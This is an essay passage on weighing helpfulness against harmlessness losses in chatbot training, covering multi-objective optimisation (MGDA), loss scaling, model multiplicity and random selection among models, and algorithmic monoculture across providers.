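Using the same formula for both losses puts them in the same units, but it doesn't make equal reductions in them equally important. Suppose 5% of harmlessness comparisons concern grave dangers and 95% concern rude wording. If training lowers the loss by 0.105 on the wording comparisons and leaves it unchanged on the others, the average harmlessness loss falls by about 0.1. MGDA treats this as equal to a fall of 0.1 in the helpfulness loss, although the model has become no safer with respect to the grave dangers.

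Protecting the worst-off is also less appealing here than in a network, where the worst-served user is a person or company with a slow connection. A loss is an average over comparisons, and the people with most at stake may account for only a small part of it. A developer could make avoiding grave dangers a separate goal, which MGDA would then protect, but deciding which goals deserve their own loss is another value judgement.

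### Are fixed weights arbitrary too?

In the table, equal fixed weights moved further than any other method. Vári-Kakas and colleagues use them as a "neutral baseline" because their datasets share a source and have no built-in ranking. But the weights are neutral only relative to the chosen units. Developers also often tune weights by hand to raise a benchmark score. A defender of MGDA can therefore argue that accidents of scale affect everyone's balance.

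This reply works against default weights, but not against weights chosen for their effects. Suppose a developer has compared several models and settled on the balance at s = 0. If the helpfulness loss is then multiplied by ten, the developer can keep the chosen model by lowering that loss's weight from 0.50 to 0.09 (own calculation).

A developer can also inspect the model that MGDA produces and reject it if the balance is wrong. Approving one candidate is weaker than comparing several, but it is still a considered decision. The more basic difference is whether someone examined the alternatives and can defend the result, which is possible with either MGDA or an explicit weight. An explicit weight makes the alternatives easier to compare because the developer can adjust it, but it doesn't guarantee that anybody compared them. Outsiders also can't judge the weight without knowing the loss scales.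 They can more easily dispute a statement of which borderline requests the model should answer.

### Choosing at random among good models

Researchers who study model multiplicity ask a related question about predictive models, such as those that predict who will repay a loan. Many models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about individual applicants. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, argue that accuracy then does not explain why a rejected applicant was judged by this model rather than an equally accurate one that would have approved the loan.

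They distinguish an arbitrary selection, which nobody thought about, from a random one, which somebody deliberately left to chance. They propose that developers write down and justify what a model must do beyond being accurate, such as having nearly equal true-positive rates across demographic groups. Several models will usually meet these requirements, and the developer then picks a documented method for choosing among them. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) explains why some choice will remain, citing a proof that multiplicity is inevitable with finite data.

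This argument applies directly to two chatbots that have the same overall balance but refuse different requests because of their random seeds. It applies less well to two points on a Pareto front, because one model is more helpful and the other more harmless. They are equally good only if somebody judges that the gain in helpfulness offsets the loss in harmlessness. A developer could make that judgement by setting limits on harmful answers and needless refusals, then choosing at random among the models that meet both. Chance also affects which model minibatch MGDA produces, but the method sets no such limits.

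Black and colleagues describe three ways to choose among the qualifying models, which suit chatbots to different degrees:

- A majority vote among the models would smooth out differences between seeds. It would not correct a balance set by noise, because every run shares that shift.
- Drawing a new model for each decision suits cases such as advertising, where stakes are low and decisions frequent. For a dangerous request, it invites repeated attempts. If 30% of the models answer, ten independent tries succeed at least once 97% of the time (own calculation).
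- Drawing one model and using it for everyone avoids this problem, but every user then depends on the same draw.

### One model for many users

According to Black and colleagues, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrary algorithmic decisions are a problem only when the same algorithm shuts a person out everywhere. Someone rejected by one lender for a poor reason can try another, unless all lenders use the same model. Black and colleagues disagree, pointing to American credit laws that seem designed to prevent arbitrary decisions whether or not the applicant has alternatives.

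On Creel and Hellman's view, a chatbot that needlessly refuses a nurse's question about overdoses does little wrong if the nurse can easily use another. The refusal is more serious if most people rely on one model, or on several that make the same mistake. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that relying on a single algorithm makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere, and find that considerations about people's control over their own outcomes count both for and against it.

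The argument applies less well to harmlessness, because the people it protects are often not users. Someone injured by an attacker who had a chatbot's help could not have avoided the harm by switching to a more cautious provider. Variety among providers can even increase the risk. Suppose five companies each flip a fair coin to choose between a model that answers a certain risky request and one that refuses it. The chance that at least one model answers is 97%, compared with 50% if a single flip decides for all five (own calculation). The higher chance of getting an answer helps an attacker as much as it helps a nurse with a legitimate question.

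Human reviewers can sometimes keep an arbitrary choice of model from making the final decision arbitrary. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts* (2026) tests this in college admissions by randomly assigning which of two equally accurate models' scores a reviewer sees. Chatbot replies usually reach users without human review, so a balance that nobody considered directly affects users and the people they might harm.
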